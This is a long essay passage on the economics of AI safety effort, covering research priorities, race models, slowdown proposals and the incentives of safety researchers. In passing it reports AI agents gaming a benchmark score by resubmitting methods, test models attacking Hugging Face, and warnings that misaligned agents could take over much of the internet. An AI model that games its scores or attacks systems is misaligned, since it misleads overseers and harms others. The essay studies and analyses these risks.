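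If companies favour safety work that is easy to measure or helps to sell products, their published research should show it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, a broader category than work on catastrophic harm. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

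That figure alone is weak evidence about commercial incentives, because the share for universities, which had no chatbots to sell, was only 6%. The breakdown by subject is more informative. Misinformation accounted for about 0.5% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities', while accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, accounted for 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities'. Accuracy is relatively easy to score, and customers will pay for it.

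Strauss and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that companies avoid publishing evidence that could be used against them in court, and that many company researchers worry more about future catastrophes than present harms. The study's method may also have affected the results, because it identified papers' subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords and could not count research that companies kept private.

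### Automated work on measurable failures

Measurable safety work is also becoming much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in small open models. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

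Twenty-eight experienced researchers also contributed ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. In an early trial on a much stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent raised the model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65% in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

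The design of the experiment also suggests how to make scores safer to reward. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues therefore combined the benchmarks into one score, which fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. This left the agents no reason to sacrifice one benchmark for another. The researchers also checked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

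Agents have nothing to optimise where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues give new and rare failures as examples, and warn that progress will be slower on failures that appear only over days of work. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's recommendation to put easily measured tasks in separate jobs from the rest. Dividing the work this way would free researchers to look for unknown dangers, provided that managers keep funding a search that may have no results to show.

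Managers also have to divide computing power, and the agents can use more of it to get better scores within days. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a benchmark, but someone would first have to find the examples.

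## How AI developers differ from the firms in standard models

In economists' standard models of accidents, safety work costs a firm money and earns it nothing, accidents hurt other people, and a firm can remove a danger by staying out of a dangerous business. The models also leave out the firm's rivals. None of this quite fits AI developers. Some of the differences give them more reason to take care, and others less.

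### Customers who pay for safety

If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. It will therefore pay more for an AI model that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to explain how a developer can profit from safety. In the model, one provider first chooses an amount of safety training, n. Several competing businesses then negotiate their fees with the provider, decide how much safety training of their own to add, k, and compete for customers. Each business has a cost per unit of output of

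a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained AI model, b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β reflects how quickly extra training prevents them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general training only partly suits each business's task. In the main version, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer product.

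Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to win customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra safety training costs the provider $6 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten travel agencies. If the provider can negotiate only half of that $10 million gain, it receives $5 million and skips the training, although the training would have made the industry as a whole $4 million better off.

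David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, has made a similar case for relying on customers. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably and that it is "simply good business" for developers to give up some power for reliability.

This may be true of everyday errors, but Tsoy's model covers only those and excludes catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In the model, harm to anyone else matters only if it costs a business customer money through a fine or bad publicity. OpenAI was running its own tests on the models when they attacked Hugging Face, so no customer was using them.

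Before they negotiate, the businesses in the model also know how much the provider has spent on safety. Real customers are outsiders who can learn from daily use how often a chatbot gives bad advice, but not how well its developer guards against a rare disaster. A developer could cut that work and keep charging the same price.

Safety rules can also have unexpected effects when two companies share the work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The developer brings the system to safety level x at a cost of x², and the specialist raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². The product earns revenue of y. If the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, for a total of 0.5.

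Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then do no safety work and rely on the law to make the specialist do it. The specialist stays in business because it earns 0.245 and spends 0.240. Safety falls to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

A stronger rule that covers both companies avoids this. If the rule requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a private promise to meet these levels, because the specialist would gain by cutting back once the developer had done its share. A company that asks for regulation may therefore expect to profit from it and still make its products safer.

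Tsoy's model does not have the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler assumptions about costs and its lack of competition between specialists. Both models assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce a minimum, so they are of little use for analyzing precautions that outsiders cannot check.

### A disaster that would also harm the developer

An AI catastrophe could kill the developers who caused it, whereas a factory's owners can live far from the river it pollutes. How strongly this risk encourages developers to be careful depends on both what they could lose and what they could gain.

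Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model early. The early release would bring the public $500 billion in benefits, but a catastrophe would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of damage. The developer gains on average if the added risk is below 5%, while the public gains only if it is below 0.5%. At a risk of 2%, the developer's expected gain is $30 billion and the public's expected loss is $1.5 trillion. The developer would turn down a 6% risk because it would lose too much in a catastrophe. But if releasing early earned it an extra $200 billion, it would accept any risk up to 20%.

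Executives would also lose their lives, which brings their interests closer to the public's. But an executive who would accept a 2% chance of dying for the sake of a great invention would impose the same chance on billions of people who had not agreed to it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when shared danger would lead two firms that care only about profit to slow down. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does.

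If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year until disaster strikes. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but without any risk. Suppose they start level with each other and with safety, and that racing brings a constant risk of disaster at rate λ. They then earn at least as much by pacing themselves if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed. The firms would prefer to slow down together only if racing carried a disaster risk of at least about 10% a year. The public would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

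Two firms may not slow down even if both would gain from it. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. When the risk is high, pacing (slowing down) is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is easier to sustain if the firms also care about other people's losses.

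Developers also disagree about the risk, so the most optimistic one may decide for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five developers are considering a step that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging it safe. There is then a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and developers who don't believe a shared catastrophe could happen have no reason to take care to avoid it.

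### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how competition can lead developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

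A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, so the fact that it would also suffer in a disaster does little to restrain it.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

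se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. If e and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams take more risks to make up for their lower capability.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage, Δ, over the second team. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then receive at most s − Δ, instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to Δ/e, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

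The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once they know their own, learning their rivals' can raise the danger, as in the second row, or lower it when enmity is low, as in the third.

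This result is surprising for anyone who wants developers to be more open, but it assumes that teams make one choice and never revise it. When rivals can respond to each other, secrecy can be worse than openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that a slowdown is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons the slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

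Whether firms can see each other stop also matters. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the danger passes a certain level, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But finding out faster does not always help, because it can tempt firms that only partly trust each other to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

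*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. The study found that opponents' behaviour, the fear of falling behind and participants' own attitudes to risk all contributed to unsafe choices. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment does not show how people would behave if one player could ruin both.

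Developers may still be able to cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society but face competitive pressure to be less careful. They identified five factors that make cooperation between two developers more likely: they trust each other to be careful, they both gain a lot if both are careful, they both lose a lot if both are careless, each loses little by being careful alone, and each gains little by being careless alone.

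To see how the factors combine, suppose that a developer receives 10 if both are careful, 4 if both are careless, 2 if it alone is careful and 8 if it alone is careless. If p is its estimate of the chance that its rival is careful, it should be careful when

10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 8p + 4(1 − p),

which means when p is at least one half. Because the rival's effort is hidden, p is a guess. Two developers that would both prefer to be careful can end up careless because neither believes the other.

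If a developer got 12 instead of 8 for being careless alone, trust would no longer be enough, because each developer would do better by being careless whatever its rival did. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, and supporters of racing often describe AI this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that these supporters overestimate the prize for winning and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race.

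### "Better us than them"

An electricity company can avoid the danger of a nuclear plant by not building it, but an AI developer that decides not to build a dangerous system may leave the work to a less careful rival. Suppose a rival is about to build a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful developer could build it first with an 8% chance. If only the first system built affects the risk, the careful developer lowers it by two percentage points by going first.

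In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's existence could lower the overall risk from AI. He expects this to happen through a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety techniques and compete with it to be responsible. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

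In the example, comparing the careful developer's 8% risk with its rival's 10% settles the question only if the careful developer replaces its rival. If both build their systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.2%, compared with 10% if the careful developer stays out.

A careful developer that enters the race may also make its rival hurry. Suppose that only the first system matters, each developer is equally likely to finish first, and the competition raises the rival's risk from 10% to 12%. If the careful developer's own risk is 8%, the average is 10%, so its entry has not reduced the risk. With a risk of 2%, it would bring the average down to 7%, and entering would be worthwhile. The argument for entering therefore holds only if the new developer is much more careful than its rival, or if the rival would have moved just as fast anyway.

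Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade-off because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", and points out that a company can set an example from second place.

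Every developer can also believe that it is more careful than its rivals, because it knows its own precautions well and has to guess at theirs. Suppose that five developers each put their own risk of causing a catastrophe at 8% and each rival's at 10%, but the true figure is 10% for all of them. All five build, each believing that it is making the world safer. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%.

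Outside evaluators could in principle compare developers' precautions and tell some developers they are wrong, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. Amodei's evidence from recruits is relevant, but it comes from the company that benefits from the argument. Rivals that want to impress recruits also have the most reason to copy the practices recruits can see. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders would have to trust the company to reach that conclusion.

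### The calls for a slowdown

If each developer builds because the others will, an agreement to slow down could help them all. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents could do. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

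Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, including China.

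The heads of several rival companies agreed with Dario Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the general direction. They disagreed on how to do it. Amodei wanted a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. A White House accord later endorsed similar steps, and in November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

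Smaller companies objected that a slowdown would protect the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models said that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Bellamy estimated that the institute's own model was about six months behind the best. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the leading companies a cartel.

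Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

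A freeze could reduce the danger even if the leaders profited from it. In the race model, having fewer teams usually makes a disaster less likely, so the same agreement could make AI both safer and more expensive. The leaders' gain would depend on the agreement's design, because limits on only the most advanced models would let smaller companies catch up, while a freeze on everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage.

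Other critics feared that China would overtake the United States. NPR reported that President Trump wrote that fears of AI endangering humanity were overblown and that only China was happy about a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, describing the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, favoured a negotiated freeze with China, which would address the American critics' fear if each country could check that the other was complying.

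Sacks asked why Anthropic and OpenAI needed anyone's permission to slow down, since they led the field and could do so whenever they liked. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* partly supports this. When the risk is high enough, a firm that is well ahead may find it profitable to pause until its rival or safety research catches up. Two firms that are close together are less able to wait, and each needs to know that the other has really paused. Sacks also remarked that outsiders cannot see what is in the companies' laboratories. This makes it hard to verify both a rival's pause and the danger that is supposed to justify it. Evaluators with the same access as employees could help with both, and admitting them was the only step that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take without waiting for a law.

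## What motivates safety staff, and how managers judge their work

Even a developer's own managers often cannot tell how hard employees have looked for problems. Bonuses for measurable work can draw staff away from safety, so a developer may do better to hire people who would look hard without a bonus.

### Workers who share a mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled employers that pursue a mission and motivated workers, who value the result of the work itself and not only the pay. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, gives a simple version in which a project either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort e, which is also the chance of success, at a personal cost of ½ce². Success earns the worker a bonus b and brings satisfaction that the worker values at θ. The worker's best choice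 is

e = (b + θ)/c.

Satisfaction therefore works like a bonus that the employer does not have to pay. If success is worth 1 to the employer, the most profitable bonus is

b = (1 − θ)/2,

which falls as the worker cares more and reaches zero when θ is 1.

In an invented example, c is 1 and success is worth $1 million to the company. A worker who is indifferent to the mission gets a bonus of $500,000 and succeeds half the time. A worker who values success at $400,000 gets a bonus of $300,000 and succeeds 70% of the time.

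The same person can be motivated at one employer and indifferent at another. In a hypothetical example, one employer works to prevent biological attacks and another works to prevent cyberattacks. One worker cares only about preventing biological attacks, and a second cares only about preventing cyberattacks. If each worker joins the employer whose mission they share, both success rates rise from 50% to 70% and both bonuses fall.

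The main condition is that the job is already attractive enough for the worker to take it. If a rival makes a better offer, the employer has to raise the bonus to

b = √(2c(u − w)) − θ,

where u is the value of the rival's offer and w is the basic wage. The sum b + θ is then the same for every worker, and so is effort. In the example, a rival's offer worth $320,000 more than the basic wage has these effects:

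| Worker | Bonus without the offer | Chance of success | Bonus with the offer | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | $500,000 | 50% | $800,000 | 80% |
| Motivated | $300,000 | 70% | $400,000 | 80% |

AI companies compete hard for researchers. If the model is right, their safety staff's convictions may save the companies money without making the staff work any harder.

The model also assumes that the employer can tell whether the project succeeded. Ghatak considers what happens if the employer's information is correct only with probability q. With c equal to 1, effort becomes

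e = b(2q − 1) + θ.

When q is one half, the employer's judgment is no more accurate than a coin toss, so the bonus has no effect. Effort then depends entirely on how much the worker cares, which is why motivation matters more in safety work than in jobs with clear results.

### Experiments on mission and effort

People choose their employers, so it is hard to tell from ordinary workplaces whether a shared mission makes them work harder. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people to missions at random. Before the 2012 US presidential election, they surveyed students' political views. Weeks later, 207 of the students spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio, either for the candidate they supported or for his opponent. Everyone received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

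In Carpenter and Gong's experiment, students working for their own side (matched) finished 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 finished by students working for the other side (mismatched). Paying by the letter raised output by 86% among mismatched students, from 6.3 letters to 11.8, but by only 13% among matched students, from 14.7 to 16.6. In Ghatak's simple version, a given bonus adds the same amount of effort for everyone, so the experiment suggests that a company with well-matched staff would gain even less from bonuses than that version implies.

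Much of the gap came from people who disliked the cause. Compared with students who had no strong preference, matched students produced about a quarter more and mismatched students 43% less. At least a quarter of the mismatched students did not finish a single letter. An engineer who thinks fears about AI are silly might likewise do less safety testing than one with no opinion. However, the students worked for only a quarter of an hour, and their output was easier to check than safety work is.

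Fehrler and Kosfeld (2014), in *Pro-social missions and worker motivation*, got a different result in a laboratory labour market. Letting people choose the mission of their job did not make them work harder. Surprised, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people could give up some money to work for their preferred mission. About a third did, and they worked substantially harder. Carpenter and Gong point out that most earlier experiments had participants earn money for a charity, which may motivate people less than working for it directly. Both results could also be right if only some people have a mission they will work harder for, and willingness to take a pay cut is a good way to identify them.

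Low pay could also put off talented people. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, when Zambia's government recruited two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. In some districts the recruitment posters read "Want to serve your community?", and in others they advertised skills and a career. All the recruits then received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work would come from who had applied, not from what they hoped to gain.

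The career posters attracted applicants who cared less about the community on average. But the selection panels gave talent a lot of weight, and the most talented applicants cared just as much whichever poster they had seen. The health workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. In a 2021 critique of the trial, James Wintrup argued that such experiments can do harm. Ashraf and colleagues replied that the critique was based on misunderstandings.

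Ashraf and colleagues attribute the result to what talented applicants give up. Someone with good alternatives who still applies for a modestly paid job in a village probably cares about the village. This reasoning is much weaker for a leading AI developer, where the job with a mission may also be the best-paid one available. A talented engineer who joins may give up nothing, so the company needs another way to tell who cares about safety.

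An employer's good works can even make its staff behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, found that online workers cheated more when their employer told them about its charitable giving. The likely explanation is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad. Staff at a developer known for safety could excuse a skipped test in the same way, although short online jobs are weak evidence about researchers who have chosen safety as a career.

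### Reputation among other researchers

Safety researchers also work for the good opinion of people outside the company, who may one day hire them. Economists call this motive career concerns. In a model that Holmström developed, future employers do not know how able a worker is and judge by results, which depend on ability, effort and luck. One extra unit of output raises their estimate of the worker's ability by

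k = A/(A + L),

where A measures how much ability varies between workers and L how much luck varies. Employers expect people to work hard for this reason, so nobody is fooled, but anyone who slacked would look less able than they are.

If results vary as much from luck as from ability, a newcomer's first result counts for half of an employer's estimate of their ability. After nine results, the employer knows the worker fairly well, and the tenth counts for only one eleventh. Reputation should therefore motivate junior researchers more than senior ones, who usually decide what a team works on.

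The desire for a reputation among other specialists is a valuable motive for safety work, because those specialists can judge a paper that the company's own executives do not understand. But it rewards only what outsiders can see, so it gives researchers no incentive to do work that never leaves the company. A researcher may become well known for publishing a demonstration that a model deceives its users, but not for spending months checking that an internal monitoring system covers every training run.

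### Pay and shares

Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, but this gives each safety researcher only a tiny financial incentive to put effort into protecting the company from disaster. For example, a researcher might hold $2 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion (both figures invented). If a year of brilliant work raises the company's expected value by $100 million, the researcher's shares gain $200.

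Shares have a much larger effect on what the researcher wants the company to do. Suppose a delay would lower the company's value by 2% but remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless. The delay costs the researcher $40,000 and saves $20,000 on average, for a net loss of $20,000. The researcher will still support it if removing that risk to everyone else is worth more than $20,000 to them, as it would be to many people who choose this work. But shares make supporting such a delay more expensive for everyone in the company.

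Shares also discourage people from leaving, because companies usually hand them over in stages and a researcher who resigns gives up the rest. This helps a company keep experienced testers, but it also weakens a researcher's threat to quit if executives ignore a warning.

AI companies competed intensely for staff in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated that year that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's lead fits the theory that people stay for a mission, as does Dario Amodei's 2026 account of recruits who chose the company for its responsible practices. But its lead over DeepMind was only two percentage points, and staff also have reason to stay at a company whose shares are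 rising quickly. The estimates cover all types of employees, so they are weak evidence about safety researchers.

OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to separate these motives. Feldman, Foulds and Pan argue in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) that the company's nonprofit mission helped it hire top researchers at the start, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and 91% of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Some may have believed he served the mission better than the board did, but employees also had money at stake because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares in doubt.

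### Promises that no court would enforce

A manager who knows that a researcher has done good work can reward it later with a promotion, more computing power or a larger team. Like the testers in the first section who were promised a bonus, the researcher cannot sue if the reward never comes. Economists call this kind of informal agreement a relational contract. It holds only while the company values the relationship more than what it would save by breaking its promise.

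Let B be the cost of the promised reward, and V the amount the company gains each year, after paying its rewards, from having staff who believe its promises. Let δ be the weight that the company gives to next year's money compared with this year's, which is lower if the relationship may end. If a broken promise destroys trust for good, the company loses δV next year, δ²V the year after, and so on. It keeps the promise if

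B ≤ δV/(1 − δ).

If B is $300,000, V is $100,000 and δ is 0.8 (all invented figures), the right side is $400,000 and the company pays. A one-in-eight chance each year that the company will dissolve the team lowers δ to 0.7 and the right side to $233,000, so the company breaks its promise. The prospect of a reorganisation can therefore weaken the incentives of safety staff before anyone loses a job. Changes of leadership, such as the departure of OpenAI's head of safety in July 2026, can have the same effect, because a promise often depends on the person who made it.

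Automation can instead lower V, the yearly value of the relationship. If cheap AI agents like those in the experiment by Chen and colleagues reduced V from $100,000 to $70,000, the right side would fall to $280,000 and the company would again gain by breaking its promise. Researchers who foresee this will trust the promise less now.

Staff may also have to wait years to find out whether a promise will benefit them. The posters in Zambia advertised a path to better-paid medical jobs, which required more training. By 2019, nine years after recruitment began, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for that training, and the schools had accepted three. The low numbers may reflect the workers' own choices, but the health service benefited from the advertisement from the start.

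### How often experts agree about safety research

A promise to reward good work also requires both sides to recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on whether they can. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two pairs of researchers read each proposal. Each researcher scored it alone, discussed it with their partner and then revised their score. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

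When comparing two proposals, researchers at first agreed 53% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not help overall, and agreement afterwards was 49%. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agreed on these 77% of the time. A stricter method gave 83% but covered only 50 of the comparisons.

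Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. But more careful reading would not settle the disputes in which the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21%).

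The study probably understates how well managers judge their staff's work. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and one reader of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Managers watch their staff for months and see finished work as well as plans. The proposals also all came from the same AI model, so many may have been about equally good. However, the 77% figure comes from comparisons chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, and managers also have to judge close cases.

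These figures allow a rough estimate of how much errors in judgment weaken a bonus. If two judges are each right with probability q and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies 87%. Under Ghatak's formula, a $100,000 bonus that depended on one such judge would motivate a researcher as much as a perfectly judged bonus of $24,000 at 53% agreement, or $73,000 at 77%. The true figures could be lower, because researchers trained in the same few places may agree by making the same mistakes.

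Disagreement also makes promises easier to break. A researcher who misses a promotion cannot tell whether the manager cheated or honestly thought the work was poor. If staff recognise a broken promise only half the time, the company risks only half as much by breaking it. In the earlier example, the right side falls from $400,000 to $200,000, which is too little to sustain the $300,000 promise.

Managers could not simply leave the judging to AI. Baig and colleagues tested how often models chose the proposal that researchers preferred from a pair. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Some models changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

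All this favours steady salaries over bonuses for safety researchers, and careful hiring over close supervision. It also makes the company depend heavily on what its researchers believe.

### When motivated staff are wrong, or their employer is careless

People who care about a mission may care about their own version of it. Besley and Ghatak warned that matching workers to missions can entrench resistance to change in bureaucracies. Researchers who joined to study one kind of danger may keep studying it after another becomes more urgent. The disagreements in the TASTE study suggest they could do so in good faith.

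Ghatak describes a related difficulty, the mission integrity problem. Only the manager knows whether a costly precaution is worthwhile. A selfish manager will always say it isn't, and a strongly motivated one will always say it is, so the owner learns nothing from either. Suppose one release in ten is dangerous enough to delay. If a safety team recommends delaying every release, executives cannot tell which one is dangerous and will learn to ignore the advice. Researchers who also care about how a useful product could help people are more likely to object only when a delay is warranted.

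Motivated, skilled staff may also do harm by working for a careless company. In the example from the first section, a diligent safety team in such a company cuts the share of dangerous flaws that get through from 94% to 82%. But respected researchers make a company look careful, and regulators and customers may then allow it to do more. If their presence leads the company to release about 15% more models with such flaws, as many flaws reach the public as would have without the team. If the increase is larger, the team has made things worse.

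A safety researcher can defend taking a job at an AI company by saying that someone less diligent would otherwise take it. Like the "better us than them" argument for developers, this holds only if the researcher replaces someone and does not also help the company grow. Researchers can see better than the public whether executives act on warnings, and they can leave if executives do not.

There is some evidence that safety staff respond to what they see their employer do. *What drives motivated agents* describes an experiment designed to separate two reasons for working hard, the mission itself and knowing that the employer shares it, and reports that workers cared mostly about the second. A developer should therefore expect less work from safety staff who stop believing that it shares their mission, even if their projects and pay stay the same. This gives the developer a reason to be careful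 that does not depend on outsiders.

That reason is weaker if the company can manage without them. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024. By September, according to Feldman and colleagues, nine of the company's eleven founders had left or gone on extended leave. Founders leave for many reasons, but if the staff who worry most about safety leave first, those who remain will be more comfortable with the company's choices, and its safety team can become less demanding without anyone on it changing their mind.

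## Nonprofit and public-benefit forms as a promise to be careful

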